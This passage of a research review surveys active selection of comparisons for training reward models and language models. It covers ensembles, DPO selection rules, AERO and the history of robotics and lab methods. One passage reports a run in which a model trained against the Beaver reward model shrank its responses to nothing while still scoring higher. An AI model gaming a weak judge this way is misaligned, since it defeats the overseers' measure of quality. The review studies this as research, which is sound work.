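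An ensemble can roughly separate the two. Suppose four reward models give response A probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model is confident, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits. The difference of 0.71 bits comes from their disagreement and counts as epistemic. If all four models predict 0.5, the average and each model have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is zero. This calculation uses the information gain formula from *Asking Easy Questions*, with networks in place of sampled weight vectors.

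The calculation is only useful if the networks disagree where labels are missing, and networks that share a mistake don't.

### An ensemble built from one language model

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this approach on summaries of Reddit posts. They knew of no earlier work that had fine-tuned a language model on actively chosen human comparisons. They thought the approach could save a lot of labeling time, since 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each take about four years of full-time work.

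They started from a language model with 417 million parameters, a small model from DeepMind's Gopher family. For each member of the ensemble, they copied this model, replaced its final layer with a new, randomly initialized one that outputs a reward, and fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons. Each member gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, with equal probability, so it trained on its own random selection of about half the labels.

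The comparisons came from Stiennon's project, with the answers hidden at first. For each label, the program drew 16 comparisons at random, picked one and revealed the answer that a person had given. It repeated this 4,096 times. Two of the selection rules used the ensemble:

- The variance rule picks the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most.
- Thompson sampling picks one member at random, then takes the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward.

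Gleave and Irving also tried uncertainty sampling, which picks the comparison whose predicted preference is closest to 50%, regardless of why the model is uncertain. Over five training runs, none of the three rules was significantly better than random choice. The same was true with 1,024 labels and on summaries of news articles, which the models had not been trained on.

The researchers suggest that uncertainty sampling failed because of noise. Aleatoric uncertainty varied a lot between comparisons and was often large enough to mask the epistemic part, so the rule kept selecting comparisons on which people's answers were close to random. Thompson sampling was an odd choice for this test, because it is designed to find high-reward options, while the researchers measured accuracy across all kinds of pairs. The variance rule's failure is therefore the most informative of the three.

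Any rule for choosing comparisons also had little room to beat random choice. When Gleave and Irving trained a model of the same size on all 92,858 available comparisons, it agreed with people on 61.8% of the test comparisons, about 12 points above chance, with a margin of error of 3 points. A good rule might have added a point or two at 4,096 labels, and five runs could easily have been too few to detect that gain.

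### How well disagreement predicted error

Gleave and Irving then checked whether their uncertainty estimates were at fault. This is hard with real comparisons, because a single recorded answer doesn't show how likely people were to give it. So they trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from these probabilities, trained an ensemble on a subset, and measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the true probability on each comparison. If disagreement within the ensemble is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty, it should be high where this error is large.

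The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of 3 networks and reached its highest value, 0.36, with 42 networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the comparisons exactly by error, and 0 would mean no relation. At 0.36, disagreement explains about 13% of the variation in error. Larger networks improved the correlation modestly, but training the ensemble's members on different halves of the data made no significant difference.

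Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, people picked that summary roughly 70% of the time. The total uncertainty was therefore about right, but the ensemble could not reliably separate out the part that more labels would remove.

Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely explain why choosing failed. This is probably true, but a correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error is still useful. If both followed a normal distribution, picking the best of 16 comparisons with a perfect measure would find one whose error is about 1.8 standard deviations above average. A measure with a correlation of 0.36 would find one about 0.65 above average. Weak estimates therefore explain a small gain better than no gain. Noise in the human answers may have cancelled the remaining gain, or, as they suggest, most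 comparisons in this dataset may be about equally informative.

They also argue that the variance rule itself is unlikely to be the problem because, by their reading, it helped on about three quarters of the robot and Atari tasks in 2017. Christiano and colleagues judged their own rule much less favourably, so this argument is weak.

Gleave and Irving suspected that pretraining was the cause. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each network stays close to the pretrained model, but networks that all stay close to the same model can't differ much from one another. If that is right, pretraining reduces the number of labels needed but makes choosing comparisons a less effective way to reduce it further. Gleave and Irving did not test this by pretraining several models separately. They recommended doing so, or finding an efficient way to get thousands of ensemble members, since the correlation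 was still rising with ensemble size.

### Many small heads on one frozen network

Several later groups use a method that needs less computation, an epistemic neural network, which is designed to produce a range of plausible predictions instead of a single one. Melikidze and colleagues build theirs by freezing one pretrained model and training an ensemble of small networks, or heads, on top of it, so each extra head adds little computation. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) also penalise each head for moving away from its random starting weights, so that the heads stay different wherever the labels don't force them to agree.

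This design only partly addresses the worry about pretraining, because all the heads receive the same representation of the text. If the frozen network represents a true claim and a false one identically, each head scores them equally, and the heads don't disagree about which is better. The heads can still disagree about how much to value what the network does represent.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested several rules for choosing which responses people should compare. The best was double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward functions from an epistemic neural network and shows the response that each ranks highest, so both responses are plausible winners. It reached high performance with far fewer queries than passive collection. The best rule that used only a single reward estimate was Boltzmann exploration,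 which tends to pick responses with a high predicted reward. Infomax also had access to uncertainty estimates but performed very differently from double Thompson sampling, so good estimates were not enough without a suitable rule. As Singhal and colleagues point out, this work tested how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, and did not train a policy.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same company, reports the largest saving. Its system used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of a standard method trained on 200,000. The system used Gemma, Google's family of open models, and updated both the reward model and the language model as answers came in. The standard method was offline, collecting all its labels before training. The tenfold saving comes from several changes at once. The researchers credit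 a small bonus added to each reward signal, the epistemic neural network and the rule for choosing queries. Collecting labels during training probably helped too, since gathering them all at the start had already done badly in 2017.

Asghari and colleagues also expect one million labels with their method to match one billion with the standard one. This extrapolates far beyond the range they tested, to about 50 times as many labels for their method and 5,000 times as many for the standard one. Small errors in the fitted curves could therefore change the result greatly.

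Choosing by uncertainty has also worked with human answers. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, cut the number of labels needed by 33% to 68% on two datasets of human preferences. They write that earlier attempts to use Bayesian active learning for preference models had fallen short of expectations. Their method selects for high epistemic uncertainty and for a varied set of prompts, measuring variety with the language model's own representation of each prompt. The variety helps avoid the near-duplicates that Bıyık and Sadigh had found in their batches. The result is good evidence that choosing questions can be useful even when the reward model is pretrained.

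### Asking where the model sees the largest gap

Other researchers choose nearly the opposite kind of question. Their work uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how much training has changed the probability of a response:

r(y) = β ln(p_new(y) / p_start(y))

Here p_start is the probability the model gave response y before this training, p_new is the probability it gives now, and β is a constant. With β = 0.2, a response that has become ten times as likely has a reward of about 0.46.

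In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) pick the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. These are the pairs whose answers the model predicts most confidently, so the rule seems backwards by the standards of volume removal. They reason that a confident prediction may be wrong, and that DPO makes its largest updates when it is.

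This rule only makes sense while the model is often confidently wrong. Suppose the gap is 3, so the model gives one response a 95% chance of being preferred. The update has a weight of 0.95 if the judge picks the other response, but only 0.05 if the judge agrees with the model. A well-calibrated model would be wrong 5% of the time, so the average weight would be about 0.1, while a pair with no gap always has a weight of 0.5. Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the pairs their rule had picked, so their models were overconfident at that stage.

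The experiments used a 774-million-parameter model trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone and an 805-million-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. At each step, the program generated two responses to each of 4,000 or 2,048 prompts, depending on the task. It then chose 128 pairs, had GPT-4 label the better response in each, and retrained the model from its starting point on all the labels so far. A combined version of the rule first picked prompts for which the model's output had high entropy, meaning it was hard to predict. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the starting model's (for reviews) or to a person's (for summaries), averaged over nine runs.

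| Task | Labels | Random | Largest gap | Largest gap and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

The standard errors are mostly around one point or less, so several of these gains are probably real. On film reviews, the combined rule did about as well with 512 labels as random choice did with 768. The rules made no difference for the first 128 labels. The largest-gap rule could not have made one, because before any training p_new equals p_start, so every implicit reward, and therefore every gap, is zero.

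### The same rule on newer models

Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the combined rule again in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, using models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They drew prompts from 10,000 examples in each of three sets, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Unlike Muldrew and colleagues, they updated the model continuously instead of retraining it from the start after each batch. Several AI judges supplied the labels, ranging from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. Both selection methods chose from responses the current model had just written.

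The table shows harmlessness results for two of the better judges, averaged over three runs. Skywork is a strong open reward model. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model to its starting point.

| Judge | Model | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama, 3 billion | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| | Gemma, 2 billion | 73.6% | 72.7% |
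| GPT-5-mini | Llama, 3 billion | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| | Gemma, 2 billion | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random choice was as good or better in nearly every case. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice won for all three models, although the models trained on chosen pairs scored slightly better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Choosing pairs was also slower, taking 181 seconds per cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random choice.

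Oh and colleagues found one situation in which choosing comparisons helped. Training sometimes ruined the model when the judge was DeBERTa or Beaver, a reward model for safety. In one run with Gemma and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, yet Beaver still rated the trained model higher more than 70% of the time. With Beaver as the judge, Gemma lost an average of 9.6 points on the general tests when it trained on random pairs and none when it trained on chosen ones. Only some runs collapsed, so the 9.6-point average combines very different results. Choosing seems to have prevented some collapses, but using a better judge also prevented them.

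These results contradict those of Muldrew and colleagues less than the paper's title suggests. Muldrew and colleagues found their gains with a few hundred labels and models below a billion parameters, and on film reviews the largest-gap rule's lead shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 points at 768. Oh and colleagues used far more data and stronger models. They tested only one way of choosing comparisons, so their conclusion about "active selection" in general is broader than their evidence.

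### Gaps between different models

Melikidze and colleagues compared many rules in one system, so their study is the most useful for comparing them. They used each rule to choose pairs of responses from their 30 language models, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on those pairs with DPO and separately trained a reward model on them.

Two of the rules are new. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions, then picks the best response under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair of responses with the largest plausible gap in reward, which is the optimistic estimate for one minus the pessimistic estimate for the other. If one response has an estimated reward of 2 ± 1 and another has 0 ± 2, the largest plausible gap is 3 − (−2) = 5.

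The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The first column of results averages four benchmarks (mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality), and the second comes from a benchmark for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant.

| Rule | Pair it looks for | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
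|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | The most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two possible winners | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | A likely winner and a likely loser | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Fixed pair of Qwen models | A small model and a large one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

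For fine-tuning, infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice. The researchers found that double Thompson sampling picked good responses, as intended, but often paired two strong ones, and DPO learned little from the small difference between them. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new rules, the fine-tuned model beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Over half of the advantage of double reversed Thompson sampling comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, so it is uncertain how much of the advantage people would notice.

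The result in the last row of the table most weakens the case for active learning. The method always pairs a response from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters with one from a model with 32 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It produced the best fine-tuned model without using labels or uncertainty estimates. Most of the benefit for DPO therefore seems to come from the gap in quality between the two responses, which one can get without knowing where the reward model is unsure. But the method also produced by far the worst reward model, and its advantage disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods.

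Choosing comparisons helped less for reward models, the subject of the third explanation. DeltaUCB clearly beat random choice, while infomax's lead fell just short of significance. Reward models needed 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection, so the saving of five sixths applies to fine-tuning, not to reward models. The researchers think a reward model benefits more from variety than from large gaps, and random choice already provides variety.

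### The case for close calls

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for almost the reverse of the large-gap rules. They assume that the difference in reward between two responses is a weighted sum of known features, much as the Berkeley group did in 2017, and aim to predict the winner of every pair in a fixed pool. The learner estimates each pair's reward gap, with a margin of error. A pair needs more labels only if zero is within the margin of error around its estimate.

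For example, suppose the learner estimates one pair's gap as 3 ± 2 and another's as 0.2 ± 0.8. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty would choose the first pair, even though its gap is between 1 and 5 and the winner is already clear. The second gap is between −0.6 and 1, so either option could win. Zhao and Jun score each pair by the margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the learner asks about the second.

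They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, there are d separate pairs. One has a small gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that only reduces the largest uncertainty needs a number of labels that grows like d/ε², because it estimates every pair as precisely as the hardest one. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

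The theorem shows that a rule should account for where the uncertainty lies as well as how large it is. But half of those 200 labels are spent on a pair between which people barely have a preference. If a lab wants to improve its language model, confusing two nearly equal responses does little harm, so telling them apart may not justify 100 labels. Zhao and Jun report better sample efficiency than existing methods on both real and synthetic preference data, but they leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it. The proof also depends on known features, so it covers only the part of the problem that the robotics groups had already made easy.

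### Sending only the disputed prompts to the judge

AERO, the method by Singhal and colleagues, chooses prompts rather than pairs. The language model generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each head of the reward ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. If ten heads all vote for the same response, the entropy of the votes is zero. If they split five, three and two, it is about 1.5 bits. AERO divides each batch of prompts into a high-entropy group and a low-entropy group, using the threshold that best separates them. The judge labels the high-entropy group, and the ensemble labels the low-entropy group.

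Before choosing pairs, the program also discards those in which the two responses seem about equally likely to win. It measures this aleatoric uncertainty by the average entropy of the individual heads' predictions, and drops a pair, roughly, when the heads give neither response more than a 71% chance of winning. The language model trains on labels from both the judge and the reward ensemble, but the ensemble trains only on the judge's, because training on its own labels would reinforce its mistakes.

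The table gives the final win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, with the number of questions put to the judge in brackets. SEA is an earlier method that uses a similar ensemble but doesn't route prompts by disagreement.

| Model | Passive collection | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
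| Llama, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO reached about the same quality as SEA, or slightly better, with 30% to 40% fewer questions, though the result for the largest model is less certain because it comes from a single run. Singhal and colleagues also ran a control that many such studies lack, in which they sent the same share of prompts to the judge but picked them at random, with everything else unchanged. AERO had a higher average win rate than this random version at every budget the two shared. This is good evidence that the disagreement between heads was informative, and that the gain didn't come just from letting the ensemble label more data.

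Their judge, however, was another reward model, which always gave the same answer to the same question. This makes disagreement between heads a safer guide than it would be with people, because even a close call gets a consistent label. When the researchers removed the filter for coin-toss questions, the results changed only a little. A small change is expected when the judge makes no random errors, so this result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work with human labellers.

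### Why the results conflict

| Work | Candidate pairs | Who answered | Effect of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Fixed dataset | People | No significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues | Fixed dataset | People | 33% to 68% fewer labels |
| Muldrew and colleagues | Fresh responses | GPT-4 | 1 to 6 points on average |
| Oh and colleagues | Fresh responses | Reward models, GPT-5 | No consistent gain |
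| Melikidze and colleagues | Responses from 30 models | A language model | Down to a sixth of the labels |
| Singhal and colleagues | Fresh responses | A reward model | Better than random routing |

In the table, people judged only pairs from existing datasets, and AI judges labeled all the new responses. This is because existing datasets already contain human answers, while every new response needs a new label. Muldrew and colleagues had to repeat the whole process for every rule, dataset and random seed, so they considered human judges impractical. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a difference comes from the judge or from the source of the pairs.

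Generating fresh responses, instead of drawing on a fixed dataset, could favour either chosen or random comparisons. Gleave and Irving warn that a fixed dataset may hide the benefit of choosing, because a program that composes new pairs could find more informative ones. The driving tests of 2017 support them, since the robot learned faster when it composed its own questions. Oh and colleagues suspect that responses from the current model are already so relevant that random ones teach it plenty. They also point out that a strong pretrained model needs little steering. The 30 models used by Melikidze and colleagues produced responses that varied more in quality than one model's usually do, which gave a selection rule a wider range to choose from.

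AI judges are also more consistent than people. GPT-4 gave the same answer twice on more than 90% of the pairs that Muldrew and colleagues tested. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, 90% agreement would mean an error rate of about 5%, and each answer would carry up to 0.7 bits of information, twice the figure for Stiennon's labellers. A rule that picks difficult pairs loses less to wrong answers with such a judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing questions only by how informative they are can produce questions that people find hard to answer. These language-model experiments, apart from the work on fixed datasets, would not have revealed that problem.

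The time it takes to label comparisons also matters. Three minutes of computing per cycle is a lot when an AI judge answers in moments, but not when people need two hours to compare 64 pairs of long answers.

Finally, the researchers had different goals. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, so pairs that are close in quality are valuable to them. DPO learns most from pairs with a large gap between the good response and the bad one. A selection rule can therefore help with one goal and hurt the other. Infomax, for example, slightly improved the reward model but made the fine-tuned model worse.

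The third explanation describes the early ensembles fairly well but doesn't hold for neural reward models in general. Gleave and Irving showed that the uncertainty estimates from a simple ensemble of fine-tuned language models predicted its errors poorly, while later work with other methods found estimates that were good enough to use. Even so, Infomax, a rule that chose pairs using uncertainty estimates from a modern epistemic neural network, lost to random choice at fine-tuning, so the labs could have measured uncertainty well and still chosen the wrong pairs.

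### A test with people

An easy first step would be to estimate how much any selection rule could improve on random choice. Gleave and Irving suggest choosing, at each step, the comparison that most improves accuracy on a held-out set. A real learner can't do this because it would need to know the answers in advance, but the resulting accuracy gives a rough upper limit for any rule. If that limit is only slightly above the accuracy from random choice, a better measure of uncertainty won't help much on that dataset.

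The full test would use new answers from real people and give every method the same total budget for labelling, generating responses, choosing pairs and retraining, so a method that spends more on computing would get fewer labels. It would compare random choice, a rule based on epistemic uncertainty and a rule based on large gaps. Each would be run on a fixed set of pairs and on fresh responses, to separate effects that are mixed together in the existing experiments. Every method would need the same type of reward model and the same training schedule, so that random choice also benefits from collecting labels during training.

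The test would also need several sizes of model, for instance 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Melikidze's and Singhal's groups stopped at 8 billion and Oh's at 7 billion, far below the largest models in use, and Oh and colleagues say their result may not carry over to models of 70 billion or more. Three rules, two sources of pairs and three sizes make 18 conditions, or 54 runs if each is repeated three times. If each run had a budget equal to the price of 5,000 labels, at the 67 cents per label assumed earlier, the whole test would cost about $180,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains frontier models.

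People who had not supplied any training labels would judge the finished models. The researchers would need roughly 2,200 comparisons to reliably detect a true preference of 53% to 47% between two models. They should also measure each reward model's accuracy on randomly chosen pairs, since a reward model can improve without the language model improving. For a sample of the training questions, they should have several people answer each question and record how long each person takes. If people disagreed more and took longer on the chosen pairs, the rule would be selecting pairs with high aleatoric uncertainty, and its advantage with AI judges would probably not hold with human judges.

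## What passed between the robotics groups and the labs

Double Thompson sampling, which Google DeepMind researchers tested on language models in 2024, looks much like the rule that Katz, Maleki and colleagues used to question licensed drivers in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. Both take two plausible reward functions and show the person the best behaviour under each. Most of the evidence from citations, acknowledgements and author lists suggests that the robotics groups and the labs drew their methods for choosing questions from the same older ideas rather than from each other. The best-documented borrowing is the neural reward model, which Berkeley researchers took from the labs.

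### Who cited whom

Christiano and colleagues do not cite the 2017 Berkeley paper, but this is weak evidence of what they knew, because the two papers appeared within weeks of each other. Their omission of an older paper is more informative. They list ten papers on reinforcement learning from ratings or rankings, but not the 2016 workshop paper by Rachel Holladay, Shervin Javdani, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa on actively choosing comparisons when people's answers are noisy.

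The Stanford group cited the labs within about a year. In their 2018 paper from Stanford ILIAD, Bıyık and Sadigh cite Christiano and colleagues for the noise in people's answers and remark that deep reinforcement learning can increase the number of queries. *Asking Easy Questions* lists the labs' method among the active ways of choosing comparisons. Neither paper tests the labs' ensemble disagreement against the Stanford rules for choosing questions, so the remark about queries gives a reason for taking a different route but is not a measured result.

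Both groups also cite a 2016 workshop paper by David Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier, about a learner that incurs a penalty each time it observes its reward. Leike later co-wrote the lab paper, which cites the workshop paper for the idea that queries would ideally be chosen by their expected value of information. Bıyık and Sadigh write that their selection rule, volume removal, is based on the same principle.

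The connection between the robotics groups and the labs is looser than it sounds. They shared an aim and a citation, but neither computed the quantity they cited. Under the logistic model, a question with two identical trajectories gets the highest volume-removal score, even though the learner gains nothing from the answer.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In the lab paper, Christiano and colleagues mention one Berkeley idea, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They write that their work could be seen as an instance of it. In this framework, a human and a robot play a game in which both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward. Because the robot's ignorance reduces the reward they both earn, the best strategy may include teaching by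 the human and active learning by the robot.

In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. A human working alone would make two paperclips. The robot might conclude that the human wants paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the human's own work is worth 0.04 less, but a robot that infers that the human values both makes 50 of each, worth 50.

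The people in the lab experiments could not teach in this way, because they could only compare the clips they received. The lab method also fits the framework loosely on the robot's side. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs only the current state and its own belief about the reward to act optimally. The Berkeley comparison method maintains such a belief, while the lab method trains its policy on the average of three fitted networks. The framework in which the labs placed their work therefore suits the Berkeley method better than their own.

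*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes exact solutions to these games as hard to obtain in practice, but recommends the framework as a theoretical tool and a starting point for practical methods. The lab paper seems to have used it as a theoretical tool, since it describes the problem in the framework's terms but takes no algorithm from it.

### A grant to learn from people who disagree

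The Stanford papers of 2018 and 2019 both acknowledge grant RFP2-000 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, announced the institute's second round of grants, which Elon Musk funded and which included $250,000 for Sadigh. This is very probably the same grant, because the recipient and the round both fit, although the announcement gives no grant numbers.

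The Future of Life Institute's *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* (2023) describes Sadigh's plan to "actively learn a mixture of reward functions" by asking a varied group of people for comparisons, then examine how robust the resulting models were. A mixture assigns a share of the population to each of several reward functions, so it could distinguish between the ball-tossing participants who wanted different baskets.

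Pairwise comparisons alone cannot always recover a mixture. Suppose half of a population ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise question splits the population evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. A robot that pools anonymous answers cannot distinguish the two populations, however many questions it asks and however well it chooses them. It can tell them apart if it knows which answers came from the same person, or if it asks people to rank all three options.

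Conn announced the funding in July 2018, a year after the Berkeley group presented volume removal, so the money came too late to explain the original method. Toyota Research Institute also helped fund both Stanford papers, but the acknowledgements don't tie its money to a particular question.

The grants show that people worried about advanced AI were supporting this branch of robotics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also thank the Future of Life Institute, which planned to give 37 teams about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project in its first round, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, read a draft of the lab paper. So did Owain Evans, who had co-written the 2016 paper that both groups cite and received a grant in the same round as Sadigh. Ideas could easily have travelled through such a small community,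 but a shared funder or reader doesn't show that any particular idea did.

### A common model of comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

By 2020 the two lines had a common theory. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options. The robot needs to know what the options were and which trajectory each one stands for. It then assumes that the person picked option c with probability

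P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the trajectory that c stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β expresses how reliably the person picks the best one. With two trajectories and β = 1, this is the logistic choice model that both groups used in 2017.

A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. Suppose one route goes around a rug and three cross it. Under one candidate reward, the person dislikes crossing, so the route around is worth 2 and each of the others 0. Under the second candidate, equally likely at the start, all four are worth the same. If the robot offers the route around and one other route, and the person picks the route around, the probability of the first candidate rises from 50% to 64%. If the person demonstrates the route around, it rises to 74%, because they passed over three alternatives instead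 of one.

That inference fails if the robot is wrong about what else the person could have done. If the person could only steer the arm around the rug, the robot can't learn from the demonstration whether they dislike crossing it. A comparison avoids this risk because the robot supplies both options.

Corrections need an extra step. When someone pushes a moving arm away from a laptop, the robot calculates how its planned path would bend smoothly to pass through the new position. It then compares this path with those that other possible pushes would have produced. The robot also treats a press of the off switch as a comparison between its planned trajectory and one in which it stops at that moment and stays still.

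The formula also shows how closely the 2017 methods were related. The Berkeley group used it to update a belief about the reward, while the labs used it to fit a single reward. Jeon and colleagues cite the neural networks of Christiano's and Ibarz's groups as recent examples of such fitting.

Jeon and colleagues then let a robot use information gain to choose which type of feedback to request. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons were best later. Ibarz and colleagues at the labs and Palan and colleagues at Stanford had both set that order by hand.

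In their survey of earlier work, Jeon and colleagues say that Holladay's paper proposed active queries, the Berkeley paper built the queries from scratch, and the lab paper introduced neural rewards. This works as a list of what each paper added, but it doesn't show that each built on the last, and the lab paper cites neither of the other two. There was direct contact by 2020, though, since Jeon and colleagues thank Paul Christiano for his comments on their manuscript.

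### The people, and the open problems of 2023

Dragan and Sadigh both later took on roles at Google DeepMind. They could have brought ideas from robotics with them, but they arrived too late to have influenced the methods of 2017, and their appointments alone don't show that the lab adopted their way of choosing questions.

One researcher inside the labs, Geoffrey Irving, returned to the subject four years after he, Ibarz and colleagues dropped ensemble disagreement in their Atari paper. He and Gleave tested active selection on language models.

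In 2023, many of the university researchers co-wrote a review of RLHF's weaknesses, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). The last five of its 32 authors are Bıyık, Dragan, Krueger, Sadigh and Hadfield-Menell, and none of the 32 lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. The review counts robot-control work by Bıyık, Lee's group, and Hejna and Sadigh as RLHF, alongside work on language models. Dragan and Sadigh had also co-written the Berkeley paper, but the review credits Christiano's 2017 paper with popularising the standard method.

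Casper and colleagues discuss choosing questions only briefly in their review. Ideally, they write, the examples that people judge should resemble those the finished system will encounter, with extra weight on those that are difficult for the reward model. They recommend examples that are varied, adversarial or uncertain for the reward model. They cite the 2017 lab paper in support of choosing uncertain examples, although choosing by disagreement had no consistent advantage there. They also warn, citing Gleave and Irving, that measures of confidence in deep learning can be unreliable, and they call the selection of varied data an open problem.

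They also describe how errors can build up when the questions come from the policy's own output. As with best-of-n sampling, people see behaviour whose reward is overestimated, while behaviour whose reward is underestimated disappears before anyone can correct the mistake. Picking the most uncertain pairs from what remains cannot bring it back. A robot that composes its own trajectories could, if its features and its belief still allow that the behaviour might be good.

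Another of their examples shows a limit of comparisons themselves. Option A is always worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but people recognise this in only 40% of cases and score it as 0 in the rest. They will prefer A in 60% of comparisons, even though their scores for B average 4. Asking about this pair more often would only make the robot more confident in the wrong ranking.

In their review, Casper and colleagues discuss disagreement between people using both the agreement rates from the language-model projects and the distinct groups of users that Bıyık and Sadigh found in 2018. They conclude that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, which is close to the starting point of Sadigh's grant. They also cite a proof that binary preferences cannot identify a mixture of rewards without further context, as in the example of the two populations.

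### Common ancestors or borrowing

The robotics groups and the labs probably took their model of how people answer from shared older sources rather than from each other. The formula was already decades old, so neither group needed the other to find it. Christiano and colleagues credit statistics and psychology for it, and *Asking Easy Questions* cites psychology and neuroscience.

The same is true of most ideas about choosing questions. Both groups built on the active learners of 2012 to 2014, and the Berkeley group also drew on Dragan's 2016 workshop paper. The Stanford group took information gain from general machine learning. *Asking Easy Questions* cites, among other sources, a 2011 paper by Houlsby and colleagues on Bayesian active learning for classification and preferences. Language-model researchers could have taken the idea from there too, so their use of it is not evidence that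 they got it from the roboticists.

A 2019 OpenAI paper is also evidence against much influence from Stanford. When Ziegler and colleagues considered choosing comparisons in batches, they turned to methods from supervised learning, although Bıyık and Sadigh at Stanford had published rules for choosing such batches the year before. But Ziegler and colleagues may have known those rules and seen no use for them without hand-coded features.

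The neural reward model, by contrast, clearly passed from the labs to the robotics groups, four years after both had published their first methods. PEBBLE, the 2021 method from Berkeley, started from the labs' reward model and considered their disagreement rule as one way of choosing questions. Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote PEBBLE, had also co-written the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The *B-Pref* benchmark, which Dragan co-wrote, then tested an updated version of the labs' method directly.

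The evidence that the robotics groups influenced the labs is weaker. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gave the labs a way to describe their problem, and Dragan's and Sadigh's later roles gave robotics ideas a route into Google DeepMind. Showing that the labs' way of choosing questions came from robotics would require more specific evidence, such as a lab paper that adopts and credits a Stanford selection rule, or drafts and correspondence from 2016 and 2017.
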